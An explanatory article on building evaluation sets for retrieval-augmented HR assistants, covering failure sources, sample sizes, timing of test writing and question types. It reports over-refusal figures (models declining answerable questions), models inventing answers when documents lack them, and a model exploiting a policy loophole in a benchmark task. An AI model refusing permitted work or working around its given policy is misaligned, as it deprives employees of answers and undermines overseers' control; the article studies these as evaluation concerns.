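# Evaluation sets written before a retrieval-augmented generation system, and how to measure its rare bad answers

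## RAG systems, evaluation sets and rare bad answers

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way to build software that answers questions from a particular collection of documents. A search component, the retriever, finds passages that seem relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. Companies use RAG because language models learn mostly from public text, which does not include the companies' contracts, manuals or staff rules. RAG also helps keep answers current, since replacing a document is far easier than retraining a model.

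An evaluation set is a fixed collection of test questions, each paired with the information a grader needs to judge an answer. Developers run their RAG system on the set and count the answers that fail. This works well enough when one answer in four is wrong, but when only one in a hundred is, a small test will often find no wrong answers, even though a busy system with that failure rate misinforms many people.

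An imaginary company has an assistant that answers employees' questions from its human-resources (HR) policies and receives 100,000 questions a month. That volume is realistic for a very large employer. IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI* reports that AskHR, the firm's internal assistant, has more than 2.1 million employee conversations a year, or about 175,000 a month, and draws on 7,000 policy pages. Employees ask such assistants mundane questions. Afzal, Kowsik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs*, built an HR assistant with the software company SAP and listed what SAP's employees asked most often. The list is mainly about payslips and leave, and includes "If I am sick whilst on holiday, can I claim my holiday back?"

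### From a question to an answer

Before anyone types that question, the builders prepare the corpus, the document collection that the system searches. They cut each document into chunks, perhaps a paragraph or a page long. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The builders store the chunks and their lists in a database. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, call this stage indexing. They warn that chunk size is an important design decision, because a chunk that is too small may lack part of the answer, while one that is too large brings in noise.

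Now an employee in Britain asks about being sick on holiday. The system may first have a language model rewrite the question, so that a follow-up such as "and for part-timers?" makes sense without the earlier conversation. It then computes an embedding for the question too, and the retriever ranks the chunks by how close their embeddings are to the question's. Many systems then use a slower, more accurate model to re-order the top-ranked chunks. Only the top few go into the prompt, along with the question and an instruction to answer from these passages or say that they do not contain the answer. The language model writes its reply from that prompt.

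Suppose the company's UK absence policy lets employees reclaim the days if they report the illness on its first day and send a doctor's note. A good answer gives the rule and both conditions.

Some systems search by matching keywords instead of comparing embeddings, and many combine the two methods. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar note in *AI Evals*, their guide on hamel.dev, that coding assistants such as Claude Code let the model run searches itself, much as a human developer would. The model still depends on what the search returns.

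### Where bad answers come from

A bad answer is one that breaks a stated pass/fail rule. For the HR assistant, the rule might be that no answer may include a policy that is not in the documents. The system can fail at several points when answering the sick-on-holiday question.

The rule may be missing from the corpus, because nobody uploaded the UK policy or because the company never wrote one. The assistant should then decline, but whether it does depends heavily on the product. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial RAG products on 1,000 short factual questions, asked three times each, over identical documents. For 18 of the questions, the collected document did not contain the answer, which gave each product 54 chances to decline. Google's product answered anyway in 53 of them, OpenAI's in 12 and CustomGPT.ai's in 9. When the products did answer,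 97 to 98% of their answers were right, so accuracy on answered questions would barely have distinguished them.

The authors work for CustomGPT.ai, so their results call for some care, but OpenAI's product beat theirs on the main score and they released their logs. Google's product was running a small model, Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning at its lowest setting, and newer versions may behave differently. The tendency is not new. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren (2024) reported that the strong models of that time answered well when the passages contained enough information, but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when the passages did not.

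Of Google's 53 unsupported answers, 33 were factually correct, because the model had learned the facts in training. A model's training data is unlikely to include one company's sick-leave rules, so an HR assistant that gave unsupported answers would presumably invent policies. That is also the expectation of do Rosario and colleagues, although they did not test private documents.

The policy may instead be in the corpus but never reach the model. Chunking may have separated the rule from the heading that names the country it applies to. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. Their system missed a passage explaining why the Philippines gets so many typhoons because the passage referred only to "the country". The retriever may also rank the German absence policy above the British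 one. Or the system can find a passage and then drop it before the prompt is complete, which *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls a packing failure.

Even when the right passage is in the prompt, the model can misread it, for instance by giving the rule but leaving out the doctor's note. It can also make something up, such as a limit of ten reclaimable days that appears in no document. This second kind of error, usually called hallucination, gets most of the public attention.

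Fabrication may deserve less attention. Leung and colleagues ran their own RAG system on 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine, and an automatic grader marked 832 answers as wrong. Their classifier attributed roughly 30% of the errors to each of chunking, retrieval and generation, and most of the rest to the re-ordering step. It labelled only 34 of the 832 wrong answers as plain fabrication and 178 as misinterpretations of a passage.

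These labels are rough, since the classifier agreed with human annotators on the responsible stage only 58% of the time and on the exact type of error 40% of the time. Of the 377 errors labelled by hand, annotators attributed 43% to retrieval and 25% to generation. In both counts, though, between two thirds and three quarters of the errors began before the generation stage. When the team changed how it split the documents and passed more chunks to the model, errors fell from 832 to 534, and almost none of the improvement came from the generation stage.

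The employee who reads the answer cannot see where an error began, and source links do not help much. In tests by Do Rosario and colleagues, excluding the 18 questions without support, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers came with citations. A link shows that the retriever returned something, which may not settle the question.

### Model benchmarks and product evaluations

The word "eval" can mean a model benchmark or a product evaluation. A model benchmark compares general-purpose models on shared tasks, such as the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. A product evaluation measures whether one product does its job, and it covers the retriever, the prompt and the application code as well as the model. The hamel.dev guide gives the example of an assistant that cancels customers' orders. A high score on GPQA Diamond is little evidence that the assistant picks the right order, because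 the benchmark doesn't involve the company's systems.

Similarly, the HR assistant will get the sick-leave question wrong if its retriever returns the German policy, even if its model can answer hard physics questions.

Even benchmarks that directly measure retrieval carry over imperfectly to a particular system. *Generative Benchmarking* (Hong, Troynikov and colleagues, 2025) compared embedding models on real questions that users had put to a technical support assistant. On MTEB, a standard public benchmark for such models, jina-embeddings-v3 had beaten OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large on every English task. On the support questions, OpenAI's model did better, placing the right document among its top ten for 55% of questions, weighted by how common their topics were, compared with 51% for Jina's. This modest gap from a single product is weak evidence about which model is better in general,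 but it shows that a public ranking can lead a team to choose the wrong model.

Hong and colleagues blame three features of public benchmarks: generic subject matter, unnaturally clean text, and questions that may have been in the models' training data. They have some direct evidence for the third. When they gave a language model documents from public test sets and asked it to write a question about each, it sometimes reproduced the benchmark's question word for word.

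The SAP project shows a much larger drop. With the same embedding model, Afzal and colleagues retrieved the right item at the first attempt 69.5% of the time on a public set of questions about English usage, and 11.12% of the time on HR questions. Strict scoring explains part of the drop. SAP's roughly 50,000 HR articles include many near-copies that differ only by region or employee role, so an article scored as wrong could still contain the answer. Often, though, the employee needs the article for the right region or role.

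Crowding of this kind seems to be normal in company documents. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) measured how similar documents are to their ten nearest neighbours, with 1 as the maximum. The average was 0.83 for real documents from their own company and 0.69 for a collection of web pages. Closer neighbours make it easier to fetch the wrong document. Their benchmark imitates company documents with about 500,000 synthetic ones, including misfiled files, contradictions and internal jargon. It is a better substitute for real company documents than Wikipedia, but it describes an imaginary AI company and contains none of the HR assistant's policies.

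Even within one field, the results depend on the combination of model, search method and documents. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight RAG systems on two bodies of law and counted the answers with at least one claim that the reference material did not support. The share ranged from 8% to 48%. A system that used keyword search to find passages and GPT-5 to write answers scored 8% on a national civil code in French and 20% on the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, in English. Replacing the keyword search with an embedding-based one raised the GDPR figure to 36%, so a score for GPT-5 alone could not have predicted all of these figures.

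Benchmarks are still useful for shortlisting models. To learn how the HR assistant performs, its builders need to test the whole system on HR questions, using the company's own documents.

### One bad answer in a hundred

Suppose the HR assistant gives bad answers to 1% of questions. If it receives 100,000 questions a month, it gives 1,000 bad answers. Some will be harmless, and others will lead someone to take unpaid leave thinking it was paid.

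Before launch, a tester tries 50 questions drawn at random from the kind that employees ask. Each has a 99% chance of getting a good answer, so the chance that the tester sees no bad answers is 0.99 to the power 50, or about 60%. A test of this size also can't show the true bad-answer rate of 1%, because zero bad answers gives an estimate of 0% and one gives an estimate of 2%.

A trial is one run of the system on one question. The distinction between questions and trials matters because a language model's output varies from run to run. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, each test task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% for one and 50% for another, and a task that passed today may fail tomorrow. When Do Rosario and colleagues repeated the same questions, roughly 1 to 3% of outcomes changed. That variation was small compared with the differences between their three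 products, but it is as large as the whole failure rate that the HR team wants to measure.

The failure rate is the share of trials that give a bad answer, over a stated population of questions. The population is all the questions that the rate describes, such as everything employees ask in an ordinary month. The rate means very little if the population isn't stated. For example, suppose 90,000 of the monthly questions are routine and go wrong 0.5% of the time, while 10,000 are awkward questions about moving between countries or changing contracts and go wrong 5.5% of the time. Together they produce the 1,000 bad answers, a rate of 1%. A test split evenly between the two kinds would show a rate of about 3%, which is correct for that mix but doesn't describe a month of real use.

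Whether a system is scored by claim or by answer matters just as much. An employee who acts on an answer cares about the rate per answer. For the keyword-search system with GPT-5, Das and colleagues found that 1.5% of the claims about the GDPR lacked support. But each answer contained about 18 claims, and 20% of the answers had at least one unsupported claim.

A test covers only part of the population, so its result is an estimate that chance can shift. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, computed by a method that would capture the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%. When the documents did not contain the answer, CustomGPT.ai's product still answered in 16.7% of trials (95% interval 9.0% to 28.7%) and OpenAI's in 22.2% (13.2% to 34.9%). These intervals overlap so much that the test cannot show which of the two declines more reliably. Google's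 interval, 90.2% to 99.7%, is far above both. If anything, all three intervals are too narrow, because the 54 trials were only 18 questions asked three times each.

A confidence interval of this kind accounts only for chance. If the HR team draws its questions from the wrong population, or the grader passes answers that should fail, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true rate.

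## Deciding when to write the evaluation set

The HR team could write its test questions before anyone builds the assistant, during the build, or after employees start to complain. Practitioners disagree about the timing, and much of the argument is over "evaluation-driven development". Strictly, the term means writing the tests first and then building until the product passes them, as some programmers do with ordinary software. Some people use it more loosely, and the UK government's cross-departmental testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, covers every stage from planning to monitoring a live system.

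### Reasons to start early

Anthropic's engineers recommend the strict version in their January 2026 guide. They argue mainly that requirements are easiest to turn into test cases while a team is still writing them. A team that waits has to work out from a running system what it was supposed to do.

Suppose the HR assistant's specification says that it "tells employees whether they can reclaim holiday when they fall ill". To turn that into a test, someone has to write a question, find the policy passage and list the two conditions. This work soon exposes gaps in the specification, such as what the assistant should do if the employee doesn't name a country. One engineer assumes that it looks up the country in the employee's staff record, and another assumes that it asks. Anthropic's engineers warn that two people can read the same specification and interpret such edge cases differently. A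 short meeting in the first week settles this one, but if it comes up in the tenth week and the assistant has no access to staff records, the team may have to rebuild part of the product.

A team with a test set can also score its first prototype on the day it runs, and every change after that. Anthropic's engineers say that when a new model comes out, teams with tests upgrade in days, while teams without them face weeks of checking. That saving is easy to believe, although Anthropic sells models and gains from quick upgrades. *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (2025), by the technical lead on a UK government department's RAG chatbot, describes a set of 60 questions that expert economists wrote, with reference answers and sources. The developers used the set to judge new prompts and, later, a change of model, at about £2 for a full run.

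Early questions are also independent of what the system happens to do well. An article published by O'Reilly, the technical publisher, shows how a team can lose that independence. It tells a composite story, based on several real projects, of an education start-up that built its prototype first. The team generated 100 interactions with the prototype, asked experts to accept or reject each answer, and kept the accepted ones as its test set. This spares the experts from writing answers. But it also throws out every question that the prototype got wrong, so the version that produced the set starts with a nearly perfect score. If the HR team did the same, and its prototype happened to retrieve the German absence policy, the sick-on-holiday question would drop out of the test. (The article calls this process evaluation-driven development too.)

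An early set can be small. Anthropic's engineers suggest 20 to 50 simple tasks, because early changes to a system tend to have large effects. If a new way of splitting the documents raises the HR assistant's passes from 24 out of 40 to 34, the improvement is clear without much statistical analysis. But 40 questions are too few to measure a failure rate of 1%, as were the tester's 50.

The guide says to draw these tasks from real failures. The HR team can do this before the product exists, because employees already ask people these questions. The team can look for helpdesk tickets that needed three replies, or cases where two HR advisers gave different answers.

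A team can still add tests after building its system. Anthropic first developed Claude Code, its coding assistant, using feedback from staff and users, then added tests, starting with narrow qualities such as concision. The team behind Bolt, an AI tool for building apps, began systematic testing only after the product was widely used, and had a working test system three months later.

### Reasons to wait

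In their guide on hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar answer "Generally no" when asked whether teams should practise evaluation-driven development, which they define as writing evaluators (automated graders) before building features. They argue that ordinary software fails in fairly predictable ways, but a language model can go wrong in endless ways that nobody foresees. A team that writes graders first has to guess at the failures, so it will write graders for problems that never happen and miss real ones.

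They recommend starting with error analysis. Someone who knows the subject reads real outputs, writes free-form notes on anything that looks wrong, then groups the notes by type of failure and counts how many fall into each group. The team fixes what it can by improving the prompt, and builds graders only for the failures that persist.

This argument is strong largely because a grader takes so much work to build. Husain and Shankar advise labelling 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure that needs an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer passes. Suppose the HR team worries that its assistant will be curt with distressed employees, so its policy lead spends a full day labelling 150 answers for tone. The team then finds that the assistant is always polite but has been quoting last year's parental-leave policy, an error nobody thought to check for.

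Husain and Shankar also think that a detailed rubric, a list of criteria for judging an answer, can make reviewers worse at their job, because reviewers who focus on ticking items overlook problems that are not on the list. In their example, a support assistant transfers refund requests to a human, as company policy requires. Each conversation would satisfy a rule written in advance, and only someone who reads several of them notices how frustrating the process is for customers.

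Anthropic's guide describes a similar case, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 was given a benchmark task about booking a flight. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result, and the test marked this as a failure. An HR department might not want an assistant that finds loopholes, but it would want to see the answer before deciding.

Husain and Shankar allow an exception for constraints that a team already knows, such as "never mention competitors". They describe their advice as sharp opinions about what works in most cases. Neither they nor Anthropic's engineers report comparing teams that wrote tests early with teams that wrote them late, so both positions rest on professional experience.

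### Criteria drift

Some research addresses one part of the dispute, whether people know what they want before they see outputs. Much of it goes back to a study that Shankar co-wrote, so it is not independent support for the hamel.dev guide. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool that proposes criteria for judging a language model's outputs and writes automatic checks for them. The user marks some outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

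They tried it with nine practitioners, recruited through Twitter, who had all built software on language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had listed up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets, with instructions not to extract hashtags. The participants had up to 40 minutes to put together pass/fail checks for these lists, thinking aloud as they worked.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For instance, two of them first failed any list with an entry that was not a proper noun, but later wanted to pass a list if most of its entries were proper nouns. Another participant could not decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues called this pattern criteria drift, in which people need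 criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. They concluded that nobody can settle the criteria completely in advance.

This was a small study of one task, and each person spent about an hour on it. The researchers acknowledge these limits but doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because participants kept adapting to the model's outputs. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they grade essays.

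The proper-noun example is a concern for anyone who wants a strict test, because those two participants relaxed their criterion to fit the model's output. The HR policy lead might do the same after reading 30 answers about sick leave, most of which leave out the doctor's note, and decide that "most of the conditions" is good enough. But the company's policy hasn't changed, and employees who don't send the note will still lose their holiday. Adding a criterion after reading outputs usually improves the test, but relaxing one needs a better reason than that the assistant often fails to meet it. Writing the rule down beforehand at least makes the change visible.

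Later work has also found drift, with complications. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people to write criteria for answers in those two fields. Participants spent about ten minutes per scenario writing criteria from the request alone. They then read three models' answers and spent about 15 minutes revising their criteria. Five language models did the same exercise.

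Criteria shifted between the two stages, but the experts had already written many of their most substantive ones before seeing any answer. One dietitian, for example, specified that a recommended cereal should have less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar. After reading the answers, the experts, lay people and models all converged on features that those answers happened to contain. The paper warns that criteria formed this way can overfit to flawed answers, especially if a language model writes them. The study had no comparison group that got more time to think without seeing answers, so some of the revisions may have come from the extra time alone.

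Criteria drifted only slightly in a real project described by Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*. One of the researchers spent 12 weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise teachers. The developers drafted criteria from online guidance, found them too generic, and held three 90-minute workshops with teaching experts. The experts clarified the wording, but made only minor edits after comparing the chatbot's outputs with an LLM judge's scores. The edits may have been minor mainly because the software didn't let the experts change a criterion and see new scores straight away.

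*Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) reports a user study of another evaluation tool, in which some participants made their criteria more specific as they worked and others made them broader. Researchers now treat this kind of change as established. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), for example, criticises several evaluation tools for requiring criteria up front.

Drift is probably real, but its size must depend on the task. Judging lists of famous names, diet tips or teaching advice depends more on taste than judging answers about a sick-leave policy. The HR team should expect to change its mind much more often about what counts as a clear or complete answer than about whether the policy requires a doctor's note.

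### What a team can write before it has outputs

The two sides disagree less than "start early" and "generally no" suggest. Anthropic's engineers use "eval" for a whole test, including the task and its grader, whereas Husain and Shankar object to graders but not to early questions. For a product without users, they recommend listing the main ways questions vary and combining these by hand into 20 cases. A language model then adds more cases and turns each into a question, so there is something to run and read.

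The HR team can prepare the questions and supporting passages before the assistant exists, because the questions depend on what employees want to know and the passages depend on the company's policies. Hard constraints fall under Husain and Shankar's exception, and HR has many of them. The assistant must not state a policy that the documents do not contain, apply one country's rules to another, or reveal a colleague's sick leave.

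Rare failures are another reason to prepare questions early. Reading ordinary outputs is a good way to find common problems, but it can miss rare ones. If the assistant gives one bad answer in a hundred, 100 ordinary answers will contain no bad ones 37% of the time, and a reader may conclude that there is nothing left to find. Somebody has to think of unusual cases, such as an employee who moves from Munich to Leeds halfway through sick leave. Husain and Shankar recommend targeted searches and generated questions for rare failures, but mainly for types that a team already knows about.

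Detailed rubrics, by contrast, are easier to write after seeing some outputs. The HR team has to decide how long an answer can be before employees stop reading, and whether a correct answer passes if it doesn't mention the doctor's note until the fourth paragraph. They could settle this in an hour by reading 30 outputs, instead of arguing about it for a week without any.

Graders also need to be checked against real outputs. The automatic scoring for the impact-assessment chatbot often marked good answers as failures, apparently because the chatbot's replies were much longer than the economists' reference answers. The developers would have struggled to predict this from the reference answers alone.

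MIT Sloan Management Review's *The GenAI App Step You’re Skimping On* recommends much the same order: gather questions, run them, study the outputs by hand, and only then automate the checks. It suggests a few hundred questions, well above Anthropic's starting figure.

Practitioners still disagree about whether to write tests for planned features. Anthropic's engineers write tests for things current models cannot do, betting that models a few months away will manage them. Husain and Shankar would regard most such work as premature. The bet makes sense for a company that builds the models, but an HR department has little reason to make it.

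### GOV.UK Chat

The UK government's GOV.UK Chat is a RAG assistant that uses roughly 100,000 pages of official guidance to answer questions. The Government Digital Service, which builds it, has published an unusually full account of testing and building it in parallel.

*The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes the project's first months. The team worked in phases of a couple of weeks, and the first three involved no outside users. At each stage, experts assessed both the answers and the pages the system had retrieved, and their early verdicts helped the team choose its first set of components. A dozen users then tried the system, and after that the team invited 1,000 people to a pilot.

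Nearly 70% of surveyed users found the answers useful, but accuracy fell short of what the team wanted for an official site. The system failed on some questions because a page was too long for it to handle. Most of the invented answers were responses to ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

After this early testing, the team drew up six criteria, listed in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). They include groundedness (the answer sticks to the retrieved guidance), factual completeness, and how well the system handles questions outside its scope. So the team read outputs first and formalised its criteria later, much as Husain and Shankar advise, although the team calls its approach "evaluation-driven development".

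The test data resemble what Anthropic's engineers recommend. In October 2025, DSIT, the UK's technology department, published an official record describing sets of user questions, each paired with an "ideal answer". Other sets pair a question with the category that the system should assign to it. Developers can use the team's testing tool, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, to run such a set through a single component and compare the results with the expected ones.

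*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the system's accuracy rose from 76% on the earliest benchmark to 90%. The Government Digital Service credits its data scientists and better underlying models, and there is no way to tell how much the testing contributed.

Problems still appeared in real use. In the web pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, and staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. Some people phrased their questions so ambiguously that the system gave no answer. In response, the team had it ask clarifying questions.

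This is good evidence that a large public project can test and build at the same time. It is weaker evidence for writing the test questions first, because the team does not say in its posts whether any existed before the first prototype in July 2023.

### A parallel schedule for the HR assistant

The schedule below is illustrative and uses figures from the two guides where available. It involves two engineers, a product manager and an HR policy lead, whose verdict on an answer is final. Husain and Shankar recommend having a single decision-maker.

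| Week | HR policy lead and product manager | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect 40 questions from helpdesk tickets and policies. Write down the hard constraints. Ask a second HR adviser to answer ten of the questions independently. | Gather the policy documents and look for missing or outdated files. |
| 2 | Record the passage that supports each answer. Mark the questions that the policies do not answer. | Build the simplest working assistant. Log every question, retrieved passage and answer. Run the 40 questions. |
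| 3 | Read 30 answers with their passages, making free-form notes without a checklist. | Fix obvious faults. Generate 60 more questions with a language model and run them. |
| 4 | Read 70 more answers. Sort the notes into types of failure and draft the pass/fail rules. | Improve chunking and retrieval, rerunning the questions after each change. |
| 5 | Regrade earlier answers under the new rules. Label 150 answers for one type of failure that needs an LLM judge. | Write code for the checks that need no judgement, such as whether every link works. |
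| 6 | Settle cases where the judge and the labels disagree. | Build the judge and test it on labelled answers that played no part in its design. |
| 7 | Read questions and answers from a pilot with 50 employees. | Run the pilot and investigate its failures. |
| 8 | Add questions of kinds that the pilot revealed. | Rerun everything and freeze a version for the release test. |

The second adviser in week 1 is there to expose disagreements within HR. If two advisers read the sick-leave policy differently, the assistant has no correct answer to give until someone clarifies the policy.

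From week 4, the policy lead should keep a dated record of each change to the rules and whether it made the test stricter or more lenient. A more lenient rule should come with a reason based on the policy. The team also has to regrade old answers after a change, or the scores from weeks 3 and 6 will measure different things.

The plan depends on the policy lead having about 26 hours for the work before the pilot, allowing 15 minutes to write each question and find its evidence, five minutes to read an answer and three to label one. In the university project, the experts found rating whole conversations so tedious that the developers took over. HR engineers can't easily take over from the policy lead, because they may not notice when an answer applies the wrong country's rule. The policy lead is more likely to keep up the work in short weekly sessions.

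A team that has already built its assistant can start at week 3, with logged questions from real employees. The team should still do the work of weeks 1 and 2, preferably with an HR adviser who has not yet seen how the assistant performs.

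## Choosing the questions

In the first week of that schedule, the HR policy lead has to collect 40 questions for an assistant that nobody has used yet. The quickest way is to read the policies and write a question about each one, but those questions would be unusually easy to answer because they would borrow the policies' wording and ask only about things the policies cover.

Sun and colleagues tested how the wording of questions affects accuracy, using their imitation company documents. With GPT-5.4 writing the answers, a keyword-search system got 79% of basic questions right, but only 45% of questions that described the subject in a roundabout way. An embedding-based system, which should cope better with paraphrase, dropped from 50% to 33%. A language model wrote the roundabout questions to avoid the documents' vocabulary, so the drop may be smaller for real employees' questions. But employees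 also use different words from the documents, such as "time off because my dad died" when the policy says "compassionate leave".

### Scope, users and wording

The team first writes down what the assistant should and shouldn't answer. Suppose it answers questions from staff in Britain and Germany about leave, absence, pay and benefits, but doesn't give legal advice or discuss colleagues. Employees will ask for legal advice and about colleagues anyway, so the team also writes test questions on these excluded topics.

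The team then lists who will ask, what they will want to do, and which documents they will need. User groups matter because the right answer often depends on the person's contract or country. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for generating test questions by machine, offers eight intents that people may have: to look up a fact, check whether a case meets a rule, follow a procedure, understand a cause, learn the consequences of something, work out timing, compare two things, or find out which of two sources is right. A team that thinks only of facts will write "How many days do I get?" and forget "What happens if I send the doctor's note late?"

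The list of documents can be the folders on the HR site, with each folder ticked off once it has a question. This check is worth making because Sharma and colleagues found that the existing question sets for five document collections left between 31% and 59% of topics without a question.

After making the lists, the team looks for questions that people have really asked. Anthropic's engineers suggest starting with whatever the team already checks by hand, then the bug tracker and the support queue, giving priority to problems that affect users most. HR has good equivalents, though each is skewed. Helpdesk tickets mostly record what employees couldn't find for themselves. Intranet search logs show people's own words, including searches that returned nothing, but the searches are often only two or three words long. HR advisers can say what people ask informally, but will remember the strange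 cases best.

The policy lead should not correct the spelling or fill in missing details in the HR tickets. The tickets also contain names and medical facts, which someone has to remove. The hamel.dev guide advises checking that such edits don't change the behaviour being tested. If "my chemo appointments" becomes "my appointments", the question may no longer require the serious-illness policy.

Some questions make sense only as part of a conversation, so the set needs a few with the earlier messages attached. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of conversations over documents from banks, telecoms companies and other sources, includes 214 such follow-ups. The best retriever tested found 39% of the relevant passages in its top five results when it received only the last message, and 52% when a language model first rewrote that message to stand alone.

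HR experts write the remaining questions. The team has to sort its existing questions by type so that the experts know which are missing.

### Question types

Questions differ in how the assistant must put an answer together, and some have no answer. The table gives an invented HR example of each type. The names and desired responses for the four unanswerable types at the bottom broadly follow Sharma and colleagues.

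| Type | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Single lookup | "I'm in the UK office and fell ill on holiday. Do I get the days back?" | Gives the rule and both conditions from one passage |
| Several passages | "How does sick pay differ between the UK and Germany?" | Combines the two policies |
| Chain | "What sick pay does a warehouse supervisor get?" | Finds the supervisor's pay band in one document, then the sick pay for that band in another |
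| Conflicting or outdated documents | "How long is parental leave?", when last year's policy is still online | Gives the current figure |
| Missing evidence | "Can I have paid leave to look after my sick dog?", when no policy mentions pets | Says that the policies don't cover it |
| False premise | "How do I book my five volunteering days?", when the company gives two | Corrects the mistake |
| Underspecified | "How much holiday do I get?", when the answer depends on the country | Asks which country |
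| Ambiguous | "What does the travel allowance cover?", when there is one for commuting and one for business trips | Asks which allowance |

A question that needs several passages tests whether the system finds all of them. In the test by Sun and colleagues, the questions that required every relevant document were among the hardest, and none of the three systems got more than 40% of them right.

In a chain question, the system cannot search for the second passage until it has read the first. Writers can easily spoil such a question by including the detail that the first passage would supply. If the employee writes "I'm a warehouse supervisor in band C", the system needs only one lookup.

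If the system retrieves only an outdated document, telling the model to decline when unsure may not help, because last year's policy looks like a good source. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* tested a similar situation by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. According to a summary in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), instructions to decline worked well for small models when evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading. The HR team therefore needs questions on recently changed policies.

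"How much holiday do I get?" is underspecified only if the assistant can't look up the employee's country. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, a good response to an underspecified question briefly answers each possible meaning if there are two or three, lists the options if there are four to eight, and asks what the person meant if there are more.

Real questions can also mix types. The policies answer only the first part of "Do I get my holiday back, and will my insurer refund the hotel?" *When the Knowledge Runs Out* notes that earlier tests of whether a system declines to answer score one answer per question, which would hide an invented second half after a correct first half.

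### A grid for the HR assistant

Suppose the policy lead sorts the 40 collected questions into a grid by who asked them and by type, putting all four unanswerable types in one column to keep the grid small.

| User group | Single lookup | Several passages | Chain | Conflicting or outdated | Unanswerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK permanent staff | 12 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| German permanent staff | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
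| Part-time and shift staff | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Managers | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Staff moving between countries | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 26 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 40 |

Almost two thirds of the questions are single lookups, and nine of the 25 cells are empty. The set has only one chain question. It also has no questions from people moving between countries about conflicting policies, although these people are the most likely to have two policies that both seem to apply.

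The evaluation set lacks unanswerable questions partly because of how the company collected its questions. If the helpdesk form makes employees choose a country from a menu, every ticket will include one. The assistant's chat box has no such menu, so employees will often leave the country out.

Writing two questions for each empty cell would add 18. The HR experts can skip combinations that would never arise and spend the time on those where a wrong answer would be harmful. They can write many of the unanswerable questions by making a small edit to an answerable one. For example, deleting "I'm in the UK office" from the sick-on-holiday question makes it underspecified if the assistant can't look up the country.

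### Why the set needs questions without answers

A test made only of answerable questions rewards guessing. Suppose two versions of the assistant take a test of 100 such questions, and both answer 90 correctly. On the other ten, the first version guesses and gets three right, while the second says it doesn't know. The first scores 93 and the second 90, so the team releases the first, even though it gave seven wrong answers and the second gave none.

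Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this happens across the whole field. They say models keep making things up partly because the tests developers try to do well on reward a lucky guess more than an admission of uncertainty. They would rather change how the main benchmarks are scored than add more hallucination tests. The HR team can do both, by scoring a wrong answer lower than a refusal and by including questions the assistant should refuse.

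A test made only of unanswerable questions has the opposite fault, because a system that always declines would get full marks. In *Beyond Top-K* (2026), two of the systems tested never made up an answer to the five questions that the document could not answer, but one of them also refused eight that it could answer. The rate of such unnecessary refusals varies a lot between models. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), one large open model, Qwen3-235B, declined at an average rate of 12% when the evidence was sufficient, and some smaller models did so more often. An HR assistant that did this would send thousands of employees a month to the helpdesk unnecessarily.

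Anthropic's engineers met the same problem when they built tests for web search. They needed both questions that call for a search and questions that the model should answer from memory, because testing only one kind would have pushed the model too far toward searching or toward answering from memory. For the HR assistant, each unanswerable question can have an answerable version, such as the sick-on-holiday question with and without the country.

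### How well systems decline

Much of the pessimism about models declining to answer comes from tests of older models. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones, and training models to reason made them 24% less likely to decline, on average.

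Since then, models have become better at detecting when the evidence is missing. Rosenthal and colleagues report that no model handled unanswerable questions well in the previous version of their benchmark, but several now often answer "I don't know". The three systems that Sun and colleagues built on GPT-5.4 correctly declined all 20 questions whose answers were absent from the documents, but that is too few to show that the systems rarely answer such questions.

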